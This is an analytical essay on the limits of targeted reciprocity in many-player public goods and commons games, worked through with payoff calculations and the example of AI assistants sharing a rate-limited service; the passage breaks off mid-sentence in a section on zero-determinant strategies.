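# Limits of targeted reciprocity for AI agents in many-player public goods and commons dilemmas

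## Public goods, commons and reciprocity between two players

Reciprocity means helping those who have helped and refusing those who have refused. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, it is one of the standard explanations of how self-interested players come to cooperate without being forced to. It works well between two players, but in a group that shares a single good, such as a fishery or the capacity of a computer network, a player who stops cooperating in response to one defector also stops cooperating with everybody else. This problem now applies to AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf and usually run on a language model, because many agents serving different users can end up drawing on the same resource.

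Public goods and commons problems are social dilemmas, which Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, defined as situations where each individual gets a higher payoff from defecting than from cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone gets more if all cooperate than if all defect. In one of Dawes's examples, the city of Eugene, Oregon, asked residents to ride bicycles or walk during pollution alerts. One car adds almost nothing to the smog, so each resident is better off driving, but all of them are worse off if everybody drives than if nobody does. The definition only compares payoffs for the same person, so applying it doesn't require weighing one person's payoff against another's.

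### Tit-for-tat

The standard two-player social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, uses a version in which two cooperators get 2 units each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who cooperates therefore gives up 1 unit and adds 2 to the other player's payoff. In a single round, a player gets 1 unit more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

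Repeating the game changes the players' incentives. A player who uses tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Tit-for-tat was particularly effective in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the repeated game.

Against a tit-for-tat player, steady cooperation earns 2 units a round. Steady defection earns 3 in the first round and 1 in every round after that, so its total equals that of cooperation after two rounds (4 each) and is lower after three (5 against 6). A single defection followed by a return to cooperation earns 3 and then 0, less than the 4 earned by cooperating in both rounds. If another round follows each round with probability δ, steady cooperation earns an expected total of 2/(1 − δ) and steady defection earns 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation earns at least as much as steady defection when δ is at least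 one half.

For reciprocity to sustain cooperation, the players must not know which round is the last, a condition that Tewolde and colleagues call crucial. If they do know, both defect in the last round because their choices can no longer affect later play. Both then defect in the second-to-last round too, because cooperating there can't change what happens in the last one, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

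Tit-for-tat also loses little against a player who always defects. It gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, one unit less in total than if it had defected from the start. An unconditional cooperator would get 0 in every round, and the defector would get 3.

Reciprocity between two players depends on the response affecting the player who prompted it. When a tit-for-tat player withholds cooperation, the defector loses 2 units and nobody else loses anything. Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, describe the strategy's success as a result of directing cooperation at those who cooperated and defection at those who defected. This is targeted reciprocity, the rewarding or punishing of a particular player for that player's own past conduct. It also requires a partner who stays long enough to learn from the response. In the language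 models that Tewolde and colleagues tested, repetition produced cooperation, but that cooperation deteriorated drastically when co-players varied.

### The public goods game

Economists study the group version with the linear public goods game. Each of n players receives an endowment e and decides how much of it, c_i, to pay into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor r and divides the result equally among all n players, including those who paid nothing. Player i ends the round with

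payoff_i = (e − c_i) + (r/n)·Σc_j, where 1 < r < n.

The term in brackets is what the player kept, and the rest is an equal share of the pool after it is enlarged by the multiplier r. The ratio m = r/n is the marginal return, the amount each player receives from one contributed unit, whoever contributed it.

The two limits on r are what make the game a dilemma. Because r is smaller than n, m is less than 1, and a player who contributes a unit gets back only part of it. Keeping the unit is therefore the better choice whatever the others do. Because r is greater than 1, the group as a whole receives more than the contributor gave up, so full contribution by everyone beats no contribution by anyone. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, who ran the game with language models, note that its Nash equilibrium is for all players to contribute nothing. (A Nash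 equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing course alone.)

In a game with five players, an endowment of 10 each and a multiplier of 2, m is 0.4. If everyone contributes everything, the pool of 50 becomes 100 and each player gets 20. If one player keeps their 10 units, the pool of 40 becomes 80 and each player gets a share of 16. The four contributors end with only that share, while the free-rider, who takes the shared benefit without contributing, ends with 26.

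So the free-rider gained 6 units: the 10 kept, less the 4 that those 10 would have returned to their owner. Each of the other four lost 4, and the group is 10 units poorer. The same arithmetic gives the payoffs for any number of contributors:

| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | – | 100 |
| 4 | 16 | 26 | 90 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 80 |
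| 2 | 8 | 18 | 70 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 60 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 50 |

A free-rider always ends up 10 units ahead of a contributor in the same group. Contributing alongside a free-rider can still be worthwhile, because three contributors do better (12 units each) than they would if nobody contributed, though two contributors do worse.

The prisoner's dilemma above is a special case of this game, with n = 2, e = 3, r = 4/3, all-or-nothing contributions and 2 subtracted from every payoff. The incentive to defect therefore already exists with two players, but each choice affects more players as n grows.

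Researchers set the parameters quite differently, which matters when comparing their results. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use seven agents and a multiplier of 1.6, so m is about 0.23 when all seven share one pool. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses a multiplier of 5 and returns 0.5 to the contributor for each token contributed, which implies ten agents. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hold the multiplier at 2 while the group grows from 4 players to 256. Each contributed unit still returns 2 to the group, but the contributor's own return falls from 0.5 to less than 0.01.

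### Shared stocks and shared risks

Players cooperate in a public goods game by contributing to a shared good, and in a common-pool resource game by limiting what they take from a shared resource. The classic example of the second is the ecologist Garrett Hardin's common pasture, where each herdsman keeps all the proceeds of an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the overgrazing it causes. In Dawes's numerical version, a pasture supports ten bulls at 1,000 pounds each, but eleven reach only 900 pounds each. A herdsman who adds the eleventh bull to the one he already owns then has 1,800 pounds of cattle, a gain of 800, while the total weight falls from 10,000 pounds to 9,900.

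In the formal game, players harvest over repeated rounds from a stock, such as fish or timber, and whatever they leave regrows before the next round. In the version Willis and colleagues use, with n players, a restrained player takes 1/(2n) of the current stock and an intensive harvester takes twice that. If S′ is the stock left after the harvest and K is the largest stock the environment can support, the next round starts with a stock of S′ + 2S′(1 − S′/K), capped at K.

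With five players and a full stock of 100, each player takes 10 under universal restraint. The remaining 50 units grow back to 100, so the group can continue indefinitely. If one player harvests intensively for a single round, taking 20, the stock falls to 40 and regrows only to 88. Even if everyone shows restraint from then on, each player harvests only 8.8 in the next round and about 9.3 in the one after, with harvests gradually returning towards 10. Over the whole recovery, the five players lose about 13 units in total. The defector, who took 10 extra units, still gains roughly 7 units overall because the other four bear most of the loss.

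In the public goods game, each round starts with fresh endowments, so a group that resumes full contribution gets its full payoff back at once. In the commons, a depleted stock also reduces harvests in later rounds. One persistent overharvester among the five pulls the stock down until it settles at 62.5, where restrained players take 6.25 a round instead of 10. Two persistent overharvesters push it towards zero, because under this growth rule the stock survives only if more than two thirds of the players hold back. If all five harvest intensively from a full stock, they exhaust it in one round and it never recovers. Overharvesting to retaliate shrinks the stock just as much as overharvesting out of greed.

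In the collective-risk game, members of a group contribute individually toward a shared target, and all of them suffer if the group falls short. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested the game on groups of people. Willis and colleagues set the target at contributions from half the players, so any contribution beyond that number lowers the contributor's payoff without benefiting the group.

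### One service, many assistants

The running example here, which illustrates the problem, comes from Willis and colleagues. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, send requests to the same rate-limited online service, which can handle only so many requests in a given time. Each assistant can send requests aggressively to finish its own user's work sooner, or hold back to keep the service available. If too many send requests aggressively, throttling slows the service for everyone. The assistants are anonymous to one another and have no channel for agreeing on a norm. They also act too fast and too often for users to approve each request, so users can realistically oversee only their assistant's general policy.

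AI companies' web crawlers have already caused something close to this. They competed to download training data and sent so much traffic to some small code-hosting sites that the sites went down.

In this example, restraint is the contribution and a responsive service is the public good. If unserved requests pile up in a queue, overload in one minute also slows the service in the next, so the service is more like a fishery.

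An assistant playing tit-for-tat notices that the service has slowed down and infers that some others are taking more than their share. In the games that Willis and colleagues built, all a player learns about the others is how many cooperated in the previous round, so it does not know whom to retaliate against. Even if the service published a list of the heaviest users, an assistant that retaliated by sending more requests would still slow the service for everybody, on the list or off it. As Rebers and Koopmans put it, in collective action "one either cooperates with everybody or defects on everybody". That is true of the contribution itself, though a group may have other tools, such as fines or exclusion, that do target individuals.

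Whoever builds or instructs such an assistant therefore has to choose in advance whether it should cooperate only while others do or regardless of what they do. A conditional cooperator contributes more when others contribute more, and it usually responds to defection with withdrawal, meaning that it stops contributing or showing restraint. An unconditional cooperator contributes regardless of what others do.

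The argument for making restraint conditional is that it protects against exploitation. An assistant that always holds back gives up capacity to aggressive ones, so its user waits longer and may never have agreed to do so. It also gives the aggressive assistants no reason to change. Tewolde and colleagues count players who always cooperate among the second-order free-riders, because they contribute to the common good but leave others the burden of punishing defectors. Users may also abandon an assistant that keeps doing worse than others. When Willis and colleagues simulated users who copy whichever set-up earns more, selfish strategies took over in the larger groups.

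The argument for cooperating whatever others do is that it keeps the group stable. If every assistant holds back only when the others do, a few heavy users can lead others to stop, and their extra requests then give the rest a reason to do the same. A miscount of who cooperated could have the same effect. Assistants that always keep to their share stop the overuse from spreading, and restrained users keep a service that works. These assistants may also make restraint easier for others. Dawes concluded from a review of experiments that people cooperate in social dilemmas only if they have some reason to believe that others will not defect.

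It is less clear whether unconditional restraint would last. Tewolde and colleagues point out that prompting or training a model to be prosocial depends on users and companies wanting to do so, and they doubt that it will withstand real incentives. The value of conditional restraint depends on whether withdrawal changes the heavy users' behaviour at all, and on how much it harms the assistants that were still cooperating.

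## Why withdrawing cooperation in a group harms the cooperators

When a player withdraws cooperation in a two-player game, all the harm falls on the player who provoked it, but in a group most of it falls on others. Evolutionary theorists pointed this out decades ago, and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled reciprocity in groups in 1988. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, report that in models of this kind natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups larger than about 10, unless the members are close relatives, and that reciprocity and kinship alone can hardly ever sustain cooperation among 100 or 1,000 members.

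Others have already stated the reason in words. Rebers and Koopmans take their remark about cooperating with everybody or defecting on everybody from Gil-White and Richerson. *When Punishment Pays* explains the failure of reciprocity in larger groups in the same way. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2016), in *Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem*, credit the point to Grujić and colleagues, whose experiments found high cooperation more often in pairs than in groups of three, four or five. The numbers below are new calculations based on the payoff formula of the public goods game.

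### What one withdrawal costs, and whom

Suppose everyone in a group has been contributing c per round. A player who stops for one round keeps c but loses the mc they would have got back from the pool, a net gain of (1 − m)c. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (2012) calls this amount the net cost of contributing. Every other player also loses mc, because all shares of the pool shrink equally.

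When a player withdraws cooperation in response to a defector, the loss falls equally on the other n − 1 players, only one of whom is the defector. The defector therefore bears 1/(n − 1) of the harm, which is 25% in a group of 5, about 5% in a group of 20 and about 1% in a group of 100, whatever the multiplier or the size of the contribution. The rest is collateral harm, the loss that a response aimed at a defector imposes on players who cooperated. In the running example, if one of 100 assistants floods the service and another retaliates in kind, the retaliation does 98 times as much damage in total to the assistants that were limiting their use as to the offender.

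The player who withdraws also profits, at least in that round. In Rebers and Koopmans' six-player games, holding back a €2 contribution left a player €1.40 better off and each of the other five €0.60 worse off. By contrast, each €0.10 that a player spent on a fine took €0.30 from one chosen person and nothing from anyone else.

### How many players have to withdraw

Since one withdrawal costs the defector only mc, it may not be enough to make defecting unprofitable. Suppose a player defects for one round, gaining (1 − m)c, and then goes back to contributing, while k others withdraw for the next round only. The defector loses kmc in that round. If δ is the weight on the next round, such as the chance that it takes place, defecting doesn't pay when δkmc is at least (1 − m)c, which means

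k ≥ (1 − m)/(δm).

In the five-player game from the previous section, each player has 10 units and the multiplier is 2. If nobody defects, each player gets 40 units over two rounds. If one player defects only in the first round and nobody responds, the defector gets 26 and then 20, or 46 in all. If one other player responds by withdrawing in the second round, the defector gets 26 and then 16, or 42 in all, which is still more than the 40 from full cooperation.

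With two withdrawals, the defector's total falls to 38 units (26 and then 12), which is 2 less than under full cooperation. The two players who withdrew also get 38 (16 and then 22). The two who contributed throughout get 28 (16 and then 12), which is 12 less than under full cooperation. The withdrawals work as a deterrent in the sense that the defector would have done better to contribute, but most of the loss falls on the players who never stopped contributing.

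The number of withdrawals needed rises quickly with group size if the multiplier stays the same. With a multiplier of 2, a contribution of 10 and δ at 0.9:

| Group size | Marginal return m | Withdrawals needed | Surplus lost to the defection | Surplus lost to the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 2 of 4 others | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 10 of 19 others | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 55 of 99 others | 10 | 550 |

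Every missing contribution reduces the group's total payoff by (r − 1)c, whatever the motive for withholding it. If k players respond to a defection by withdrawing, the group therefore loses k times as much as it lost from the defection. As the group grows, the share of the other players who must withdraw to deter a defection rises towards 1/(δr), which is 56% here. A lower multiplier raises this share. In the seven-agent game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, which has a multiplier of 1.6, four of the six others would have to withdraw.

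These players also have to act in the same round. If 30 of the 99 withdraw, they impose most of the collateral harm, and the defector still comes out ahead.

### Group size and the incentive to cooperate

A threat of withdrawal can make contributing worthwhile even in a large group, although the stronger conclusions some authors have drawn from the evolutionary models might suggest otherwise. *The Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* (Bowles and Gintis, 1998) cites Boyd and Richerson as showing that even repeated interaction doesn't allow reciprocity to evolve in large groups of self-regarding agents. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) says that existing models made altruistic cooperation among non-relatives evolutionarily stable only in small groups.

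Consider the harshest threat, which game theorists call grim trigger. Everyone contributes until somebody fails to, and after that nobody ever contributes again. Compared with a group that contributes nothing, each player gains (r − 1)c in every round of full cooperation, worth (r − 1)c/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects gains (r − m)c once, by sharing in the other contributions without paying, and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is an equilibrium if the total from cooperating is at least as large as the one-off gain, which works out as

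δ ≥ (n − r)/((n − 1)r).

For the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, where n is 2 and r is 4/3, this gives a minimum δ of one half, the same as for tit-for-tat. With a multiplier of 2, δ must be at least 0.375 in a group of 5, 0.474 in a group of 20 and 0.495 in a group of 100. The minimum never exceeds 1/r, here 0.5, however large the group, because a defector saves at most c in a round, while every player loses (r − 1)c in each round after a complete collapse.

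If the marginal return m is held fixed, the effect of group size reverses. The condition becomes δ ≥ (1 − m)/((n − 1)m), so at m = 0.4 the required δ falls from 0.375 in a group of 5 to 0.079 in a group of 20 and 0.015 in a group of 100. A player still saves 60% of a contribution by defecting, but in a larger group stands to lose the benefits of many more contributions.

Bowles and Gintis describe a ten-player experiment in which each player has $1 a round and everyone receives half of whatever is in the pool. A player gains 50 cents by defecting, so two withdrawals are enough to deter defection when δ is 0.9. But each withdrawal costs the other nine players a total of $4.50.

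The right assumption depends on the good. Free software doesn't become less valuable to each user as more people use it, so the marginal return stays the same. The capacity of a rate-limited service is closer to the fixed-multiplier case, because whatever one assistant leaves unused is split among the rest.

Research on group size and cooperation more generally is also mixed. In *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2023) report a broad consensus that larger groups typically find it harder to cooperate, but list exceptions from theory and observation. In their model, a group gets a public good only if no more than a fixed number of members shirk. When contributing requires a small enough sacrifice, there is a stable mix of contributors and shirkers. As the group grows, the share of contributors in this mix approaches 100%, but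 the range of starting populations that lead to it shrinks toward zero, and all other populations end up with everyone shirking.

*Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation* (2011) simulated players on a grid who could copy others' strategies and found that very large groups could promote cooperation. Players in both models cooperate or defect without responding to earlier rounds, so neither model tests reciprocity.

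The grim-trigger result is about whether anyone would gain by breaking the rule when everyone already follows it. Boyd and Richerson's pessimism comes from an evolutionary model, which also has to explain how reciprocators become common. Until they do, most of their groups will contain somebody who doesn't reciprocate, and under grim trigger one permanent free-rider is enough to end cooperation. If half of a population are reciprocators, a random group consists entirely of them about 3% of the time when it has 5 members, and about once in a million draws when it has 20. Even if 95% are reciprocators, the chance is 77% for a group of 5, 36% for 20 and 0.6% for 100.

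### Mistakes

Even in a group made up entirely of reciprocators, players can fail to cooperate by accident. In Henrich and Boyd's model, players who intend to cooperate sometimes fail to, like a friend who promises to help with a house move but forgets or has car trouble. Defectors don't cooperate by mistake, just as nobody helps with a move by accident. An AI agent that intends to cooperate could also fail because of a crash, a timeout or a misread instruction.

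Suppose each player independently fails to contribute by accident in 1% of rounds. The chance that nobody fails in a round is 0.99ⁿ for a group of n players, so the first failure comes on average after 1/(1 − 0.99ⁿ) rounds. That is about 50 rounds for a pair, 20 for a group of 5, 5.5 for a group of 20 and 1.6 for a group of 100. Under grim trigger, the first failure ends cooperation for good, so larger groups tend to lose it much sooner.

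Such short runs also weaken the incentive to cooperate. A player who contributes still loses the future benefits if somebody else slips, so they have less to lose by defecting now. In the grim-trigger condition, δ becomes δ × 0.99ⁿ. With a multiplier of 2 and δ at 0.9, cooperation stops being an equilibrium once the group has more than 60 members. Above 70 members, cooperation is not an equilibrium even for players who value the future as much as the present.

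A high enough marginal return avoids this second problem but not the first. When m is 0.4, members of a group of 100 still have a strong incentive to cooperate under grim trigger, but cooperation still lasts only 1.6 rounds on average. Under milder rules, where members withdraw only after several missing contributions, cooperation lasts longer but some free-riding goes unpunished.

### When a punisher looks like a free-rider

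A player who withdraws to punish somebody contributes nothing and takes a share of the pool, just as a free-rider does. In the two-round example above, the defector and the two punishers ended with the same total. Someone who saw only the second round would have mistaken the two punishers for free-riders and the defector for a cooperator.

A full record of who contributed when would show who stopped first, but not why the others followed. They may have been punishing the defector, protecting themselves, or using the first defection as an excuse. *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation* says that group interactions "tend to blur the trails of those who defect". The games of Willis and colleagues don't even have an individual record. An assistant that sees the number of cooperators fall from 99 to 98 and then to 60 can't tell whether the last 38 are punishing one heavy user or have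 turned selfish too.

This confusion can turn a single mistake into a collapse, even without grim trigger. A rule that looks more forgiving is to contribute if everyone else did so in the previous round, and otherwise withdraw. If all players follow this rule and one slips, all the others withdraw in the next round. In a group of at least three, every player has then seen somebody else withdraw, so nobody contributes from the following round on. Two players using the same rule would take turns defecting, losing half of the contributions rather than all of them.

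Ozono and colleagues regard this as a coordination problem among the reciprocators. In their example, two reciprocators each contribute 10 and a third player contributes 0. In the next round, a reciprocator could give 10 to reward the other contributor, 0 to punish the free-rider, or 5 as the average. Suppose one gives 5 and the other gives 0. If everyone started the round with 10 units and the marginal return is one half, the reciprocator who gave 5 ends with 7.5 units, while the free-rider and the other reciprocator each end with 12.5. The punishment harms the only player still contributing and leaves the free-rider ahead. Ozono and colleagues expect this inequality to discourage that player from cooperating, and they expect coordination to get harder as groups grow.

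An experiment tested the idea with 168 students in groups of four, who played 20 rounds with 100 points each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. Some groups had a binding ceiling on contributions. It began at 10 points and rose by 10 whenever everyone contributed up to it. If anyone gave less, it dropped to the lowest contribution. This rule maximizes collateral harm, because one player's shortfall limits what everybody can contribute in the next round. But the response is also the same for everyone, and nobody can mistake it for free-riding.

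In rounds 10 to 19, groups with a ceiling contributed significantly more than groups without one. Average total profits were 2,643 points with the ceiling and 2,274 without it. A third set of groups saw the same target but could exceed it, and did no better than the groups with no target, averaging 2,280 points.

The experiment suggests that people can tolerate a lot of collateral harm if the response is predictable and shared. It doesn't establish that predictability and sharing were the cause, because the ceiling also limited how much anyone could lose in the early rounds. It's also unclear whether the method would work in large groups. If 100 players each failed to contribute 1% of the time, someone would lower the ceiling in 63% of rounds.

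### Retaliation in a commons

In a commons, retaliation means taking more. *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2002) reports that in repeated common-property experiments, early defections usually induce further ones until cooperation approaches zero. Retaliating in a commons does more harm than withdrawing from a public goods game, as the example of a small fishery shows.

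This example uses the fishery from the previous section, with five players and a full stock of 100. In the first round, one player harvests intensively, taking 20% of the stock instead of 10%, so the stock regrows only to 88. In the second round, that player returns to restraint, but some of the others retaliate by harvesting intensively. From the third round on, everyone harvests with restraint. The table compares each player's total harvest over the whole recovery with what they would have harvested if everyone had always shown restraint. A bystander is a player who never harvests intensively.

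| Retaliators | Stock at the start of round 3 | Original overharvester | Each bystander | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | +7.4 | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| 1 | 81 | +4.4 | −5.6 | −9.2 |
| 2 | 65 | −0.2 | −10.2 | −23.4 |

A single retaliator takes 3 units from the original overharvester and 3 from each of the three bystanders, so 25% of the harm falls on the offender, as in the public goods game. The offender still gains overall, and the retaliator ends up with 3.2 units more than if everyone had shown restraint. It takes two retaliators to cancel the offender's gain, again as in the public goods game, but the group loses much more. Two withdrawals from the public pool destroy twice the surplus that the defection destroyed. In the fishery, two retaliators destroy nearly seven times as much, because the stock regrows more slowly the further they deplete it. If all four other players retaliate,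 the stock starts the third round at 25, and each restrained player then takes 2.5 units instead of 10.

In an online service with a queue, the lasting damage from retaliation would depend on how much spare capacity the service has to clear the backlog, which the fishery model doesn't describe.

These figures all apply to a case where the original overharvester stops after one round. If it continues, and one other player retaliates by matching it every round, the two persistent overharvesters push this stock towards zero.

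## Strategies that cooperate only if enough others do

In a group of n players, an agent using a threshold strategy cooperates in the first round and after that only if at least *a* of the other n − 1 players cooperated in the previous round. With two players and a threshold of 1, this is tit-for-tat. In a larger group the threshold can be anything from 1 to n − 1, and any value below n − 1 lets the agent keep cooperating when at least one other player defects. Boyd and Richerson (1988) modeled competition between strategies of this kind and players who always defect, to find out whether reciprocity could evolve in groups.

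### Strict and lax thresholds

Suppose the earlier five-player game, with an endowment of 10 units and a multiplier of 2, continues after each round with probability 0.9, so that it lasts ten rounds on average. Every player is either a reciprocator with threshold *a* or a permanent defector. Whether reciprocating earns more than defecting depends on how many of the other four players reciprocate.

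If fewer than *a* of them do, cooperation ends after the first round, and a player who contributed is 6 units worse off than one who didn't. If more than *a* of them do, they keep contributing whatever this player does, so contributing costs the player 6 units in every round. Reciprocating pays only when exactly *a* others reciprocate, because cooperation then continues only if this player joins in. The table gives the average gain or loss over a whole game from reciprocating instead of always defecting:

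| Threshold *a* | Fewer than *a* others reciprocate | Exactly *a* | More than *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −6 | +12 | −60 |
| 3 | −6 | +48 | −60 |
| 4 | −6 | +84 | impossible |

A threshold of 1 fails even in the middle column, because two contributors out of five do worse than if nobody contributed.

The strict threshold of 4 resists free-riders because the case in the last column can't occur. When everyone uses this threshold, a defector gains 16 units in the first round but forgoes 100 over the game. With a threshold of 3, a lone defector among four reciprocators gains 60 units, because the four keep cooperating.

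But reciprocators with a strict threshold rarely meet enough others like them to become established. If groups form at random from a large population, they earn more than defectors on average only once they make up 51% of the population. Below that share they die out. With a threshold of 3 they need only 37%, but their share then settles at about 75%, and more than a third of groups contain too few reciprocators to keep cooperation going.

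Both problems get worse as groups grow. With the multiplier still at 2:

| Group size | Share needed if all others must cooperate | Share needed if one defector is acceptable | Share at which the tolerant rule settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51% | 37% | 75% |
| 20 | 89% | 85% | 93% |
| 100 | 97.8% | 97.2% | 98.5% |

Tolerating more defectors doesn't help much. A strategy that cooperates only if at least three quarters of the others do can survive in the group of five, where the threshold is 3 of 4. In a group of 20 the threshold is 15 of 19, and always defecting earns more on average than this strategy, whatever the share of reciprocators. A player seldom meets exactly 15 reciprocators, and with 16 or more it earns more by free-riding on them.

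A higher return on contributions makes deterrence much easier in large groups but does less to help reciprocators spread. If the marginal return stays at 0.4, reciprocators with the strictest threshold must still make up 78% of the population to spread when groups have 20 members, and 94% when groups have 100.

### Assortment

Reciprocators could spread from a small minority if they met one another more often than they would by chance. Biologists call this assortment. Among people, relatives living near each other would produce it. Boyd and Richerson concluded that reciprocity could evolve in sizable groups only if the members were closely related.

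Boyd later revised that conclusion. *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation* (Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente, 2014) models bands that form at random within larger ethnolinguistic groups of several hundred to a few thousand people. Few people move between the larger groups, so a trait that is rare overall can be fairly common in one of them. When reciprocators are rare, relatedness is the average share of a reciprocator's companions who are also reciprocators. Two published genetic estimates of relatedness among foragers are about 0.01 and 0.07.

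The average isn't enough to predict what happens, because a threshold strategy needs a minimum number of reciprocators in the same band. Their formula gives the following chances that a rare reciprocator lands in such a band:

| Band size | Reciprocators needed, including the player | Chance at relatedness 0.01 | Chance at relatedness 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 7 |
| 40 | 10 | 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 18 |
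| 10 | 8 | 1 in 770 million | 1 in 5,300 |
| 40 | 32 | practically none | 1 in 4 million |

The 1988 model treated each companion as an independent draw with the same relatedness. But reciprocators cluster, so finding two in a band makes it more likely that the rest of the band contains more. At a relatedness of 0.07, the chance of finding ten reciprocators in a band of 40 is about 1 in 18, whereas with independent draws it would be about 1 in 800. Boyd and colleagues therefore judge that earlier work overestimated how much relatedness reciprocity requires.

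The revision helps only tolerant strategies. In bands of ten where three cooperators are enough, reciprocators can spread when rare, even at fairly low relatedness, if people interact more than about 100 times. Boyd and colleagues find that many interactions plausible for sharing food but less so for warfare. At the higher estimate of relatedness, a few interactions are enough. If 80% of the band must cooperate, reciprocators can spread only in small bands with high relatedness and many interactions. The tolerant strategies that do spread end up outnumbered by defectors. Boyd and colleagues conclude that such reciprocity probably doesn't explain widespread cooperation in sizable groups, and that punishment explains it better.

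Assortment among AI agents could come from a shared developer instead of kinship. If one developer supplied 90 of the 100 assistants in the running example, each of them would have 89 others following the same rule from the first day, and any threshold up to 89 would keep them cooperating. The other ten assistants could still exploit them for as long as the service ran.

### Proportional tit-for-tat

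Under a threshold strategy, a player switches from full cooperation to none at a single point. Proportional tit-for-tat removes this jump by making the probability that a player cooperates equal to the share of the other players who cooperated in the previous round. If 3 of 4 others did, the player cooperates with probability 0.75. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, suggest that this may be a more natural extension of tit-for-tat to large groups than the threshold strategies most researchers have studied.

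It responds very differently to mistakes. Suppose everyone uses it and d of the n players defected in the last round. Each of the n − d cooperators saw d defectors among the other n − 1 players, and now defects with probability d/(n − 1). Each of the d defectors saw one defector fewer, and defects with probability (d − 1)/(n − 1). The expected number of defections in the next round is

[(n − d)·d + d·(d − 1)]/(n − 1) = d.

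If one player defects by mistake in a fully cooperating group, the expected number of defections therefore stays at one in every later round. In a group of three or more, the actual number fluctuates but always reaches 0 or n eventually. It then stays there, because everyone repeats the same move after a unanimous round. If P is the probability that it ends at n, the expected number of defections in the long run is nP. This must still equal 1, so P = 1/n.

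A single slip therefore has a 20% chance of ending cooperation in a group of 5 and a 1% chance in a group of 100. With a threshold of n − 1, a single slip is certain to end cooperation in both groups.

Larger groups have more slips, but each slip has a proportionally smaller effect, so the expected rate of decline is the same for any group size. If each intended contribution fails 1% of the time and nobody contributes by accident, the expected number of cooperators falls by 1% a round and halves in about 69 rounds. This is slow compared with grim trigger, under which a group of 100 cooperates for 1.6 rounds on average, but nothing reverses the decline. If players also contribute by accident 1% of the time when they intend not to, the group drifts between full cooperation and none, and in the long run earns half of what full cooperation would bring.

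Proportional tit-for-tat also guarantees that a player does as well as the average of the others in the long run, whatever the others do. Everyone receives the same share of the pool, so payoffs differ only by how much each player contributed. A player using the strategy contributes with a probability equal to the others' contribution rate in the previous round. Over the whole game, the player's expected number of contributions therefore differs from the others' average by at most one. The guarantee only compares the player with that average, so a permanent defector still does better than an unconditional cooperator in the same group.

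The drawback is weaker deterrence. When a player contributes, each of the n − 1 others becomes more likely to contribute in the next round by 1/(n − 1), which adds up to one extra expected contribution. The player receives only the marginal return on it, so the effect has to build up over many rounds to repay the original cost. Working this through, contributing pays only if the game lasts at least

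((n − 1)² + r − 1)/(n(r − 1))

rounds on average. With a multiplier of 2, that is 3.4 rounds in a group of 5, 18 in a group of 20 and 98 in a group of 100. Grim trigger needs fewer than two rounds in each case. If the marginal return is fixed at 0.4 instead, the requirement for proportional tit-for-tat stays between two and four rounds at all three sizes.

A persistent free-rider will eventually cause everyone else in the group to stop cooperating. The expected number of cooperators among the other players shrinks by 25% a round in a group of 5, but only by about 1% a round in a group of 100. An assistant that follows this rule in a group of 100 would be slow to abandon a service because of one heavy user, so that user could profit for a long time.

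### How much one player can control

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can enforce a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the opponent does. Strategies that do this are called zero-determinant strategies because they make a certain determinant in the mathematics of the game equal to zero. Tit-for-tat is one of them, and it enforces equal payoffs. Hilbe and colleagues and, independently, Pan, Hao and colleagues (2014, *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Public Goods Game*) found that such strategies also exist in groups, where they relate the player's own payoff to the average or total payoff of all the other players.

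The discovery seemed to challenge the idea that one player has little influence in a large group. For the most direct form of control, however, the limit is tight. Suppose a player wants to hold the others' average payoff at a fixed level, measured from what they would get if nobody contributed. If the others all defect, the most the player can give each of them is mc, by contributing in every round. If the others all contribute, the least the player can leave them with is (n − 1)mc − c, by never contributing. The target has to lie between these two values:

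(n − 1)mc − c ≤ target ≤ mc.

Such a target exists only if (n − 2)m ≤ 1, or equivalently n ≤ 2r/(r − 1). With a multiplier of 2, a group can have at most four players. In the five-player game with contributions of 10, one player can give defectors at most 4 units and can't push contributors below 6, so no target works. In a group of four the only possible target is 5 units, and in a group of three it can be anything from 3.3 to 6.7. With the multiplier of 1.6 that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used, the limit is five players, but their groups had seven.

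Zero-determinant strategies also allow extortion, in which a player claims a larger share of whatever the group earns beyond mutual defection. The extortion factor is the player's surplus divided by the others' average surplus. Between two players it can be as large as the extortioner likes. Hilbe and colleagues show that a lone player in a public goods game, once the multiplier exceeds n/(n − 1), can't go beyond

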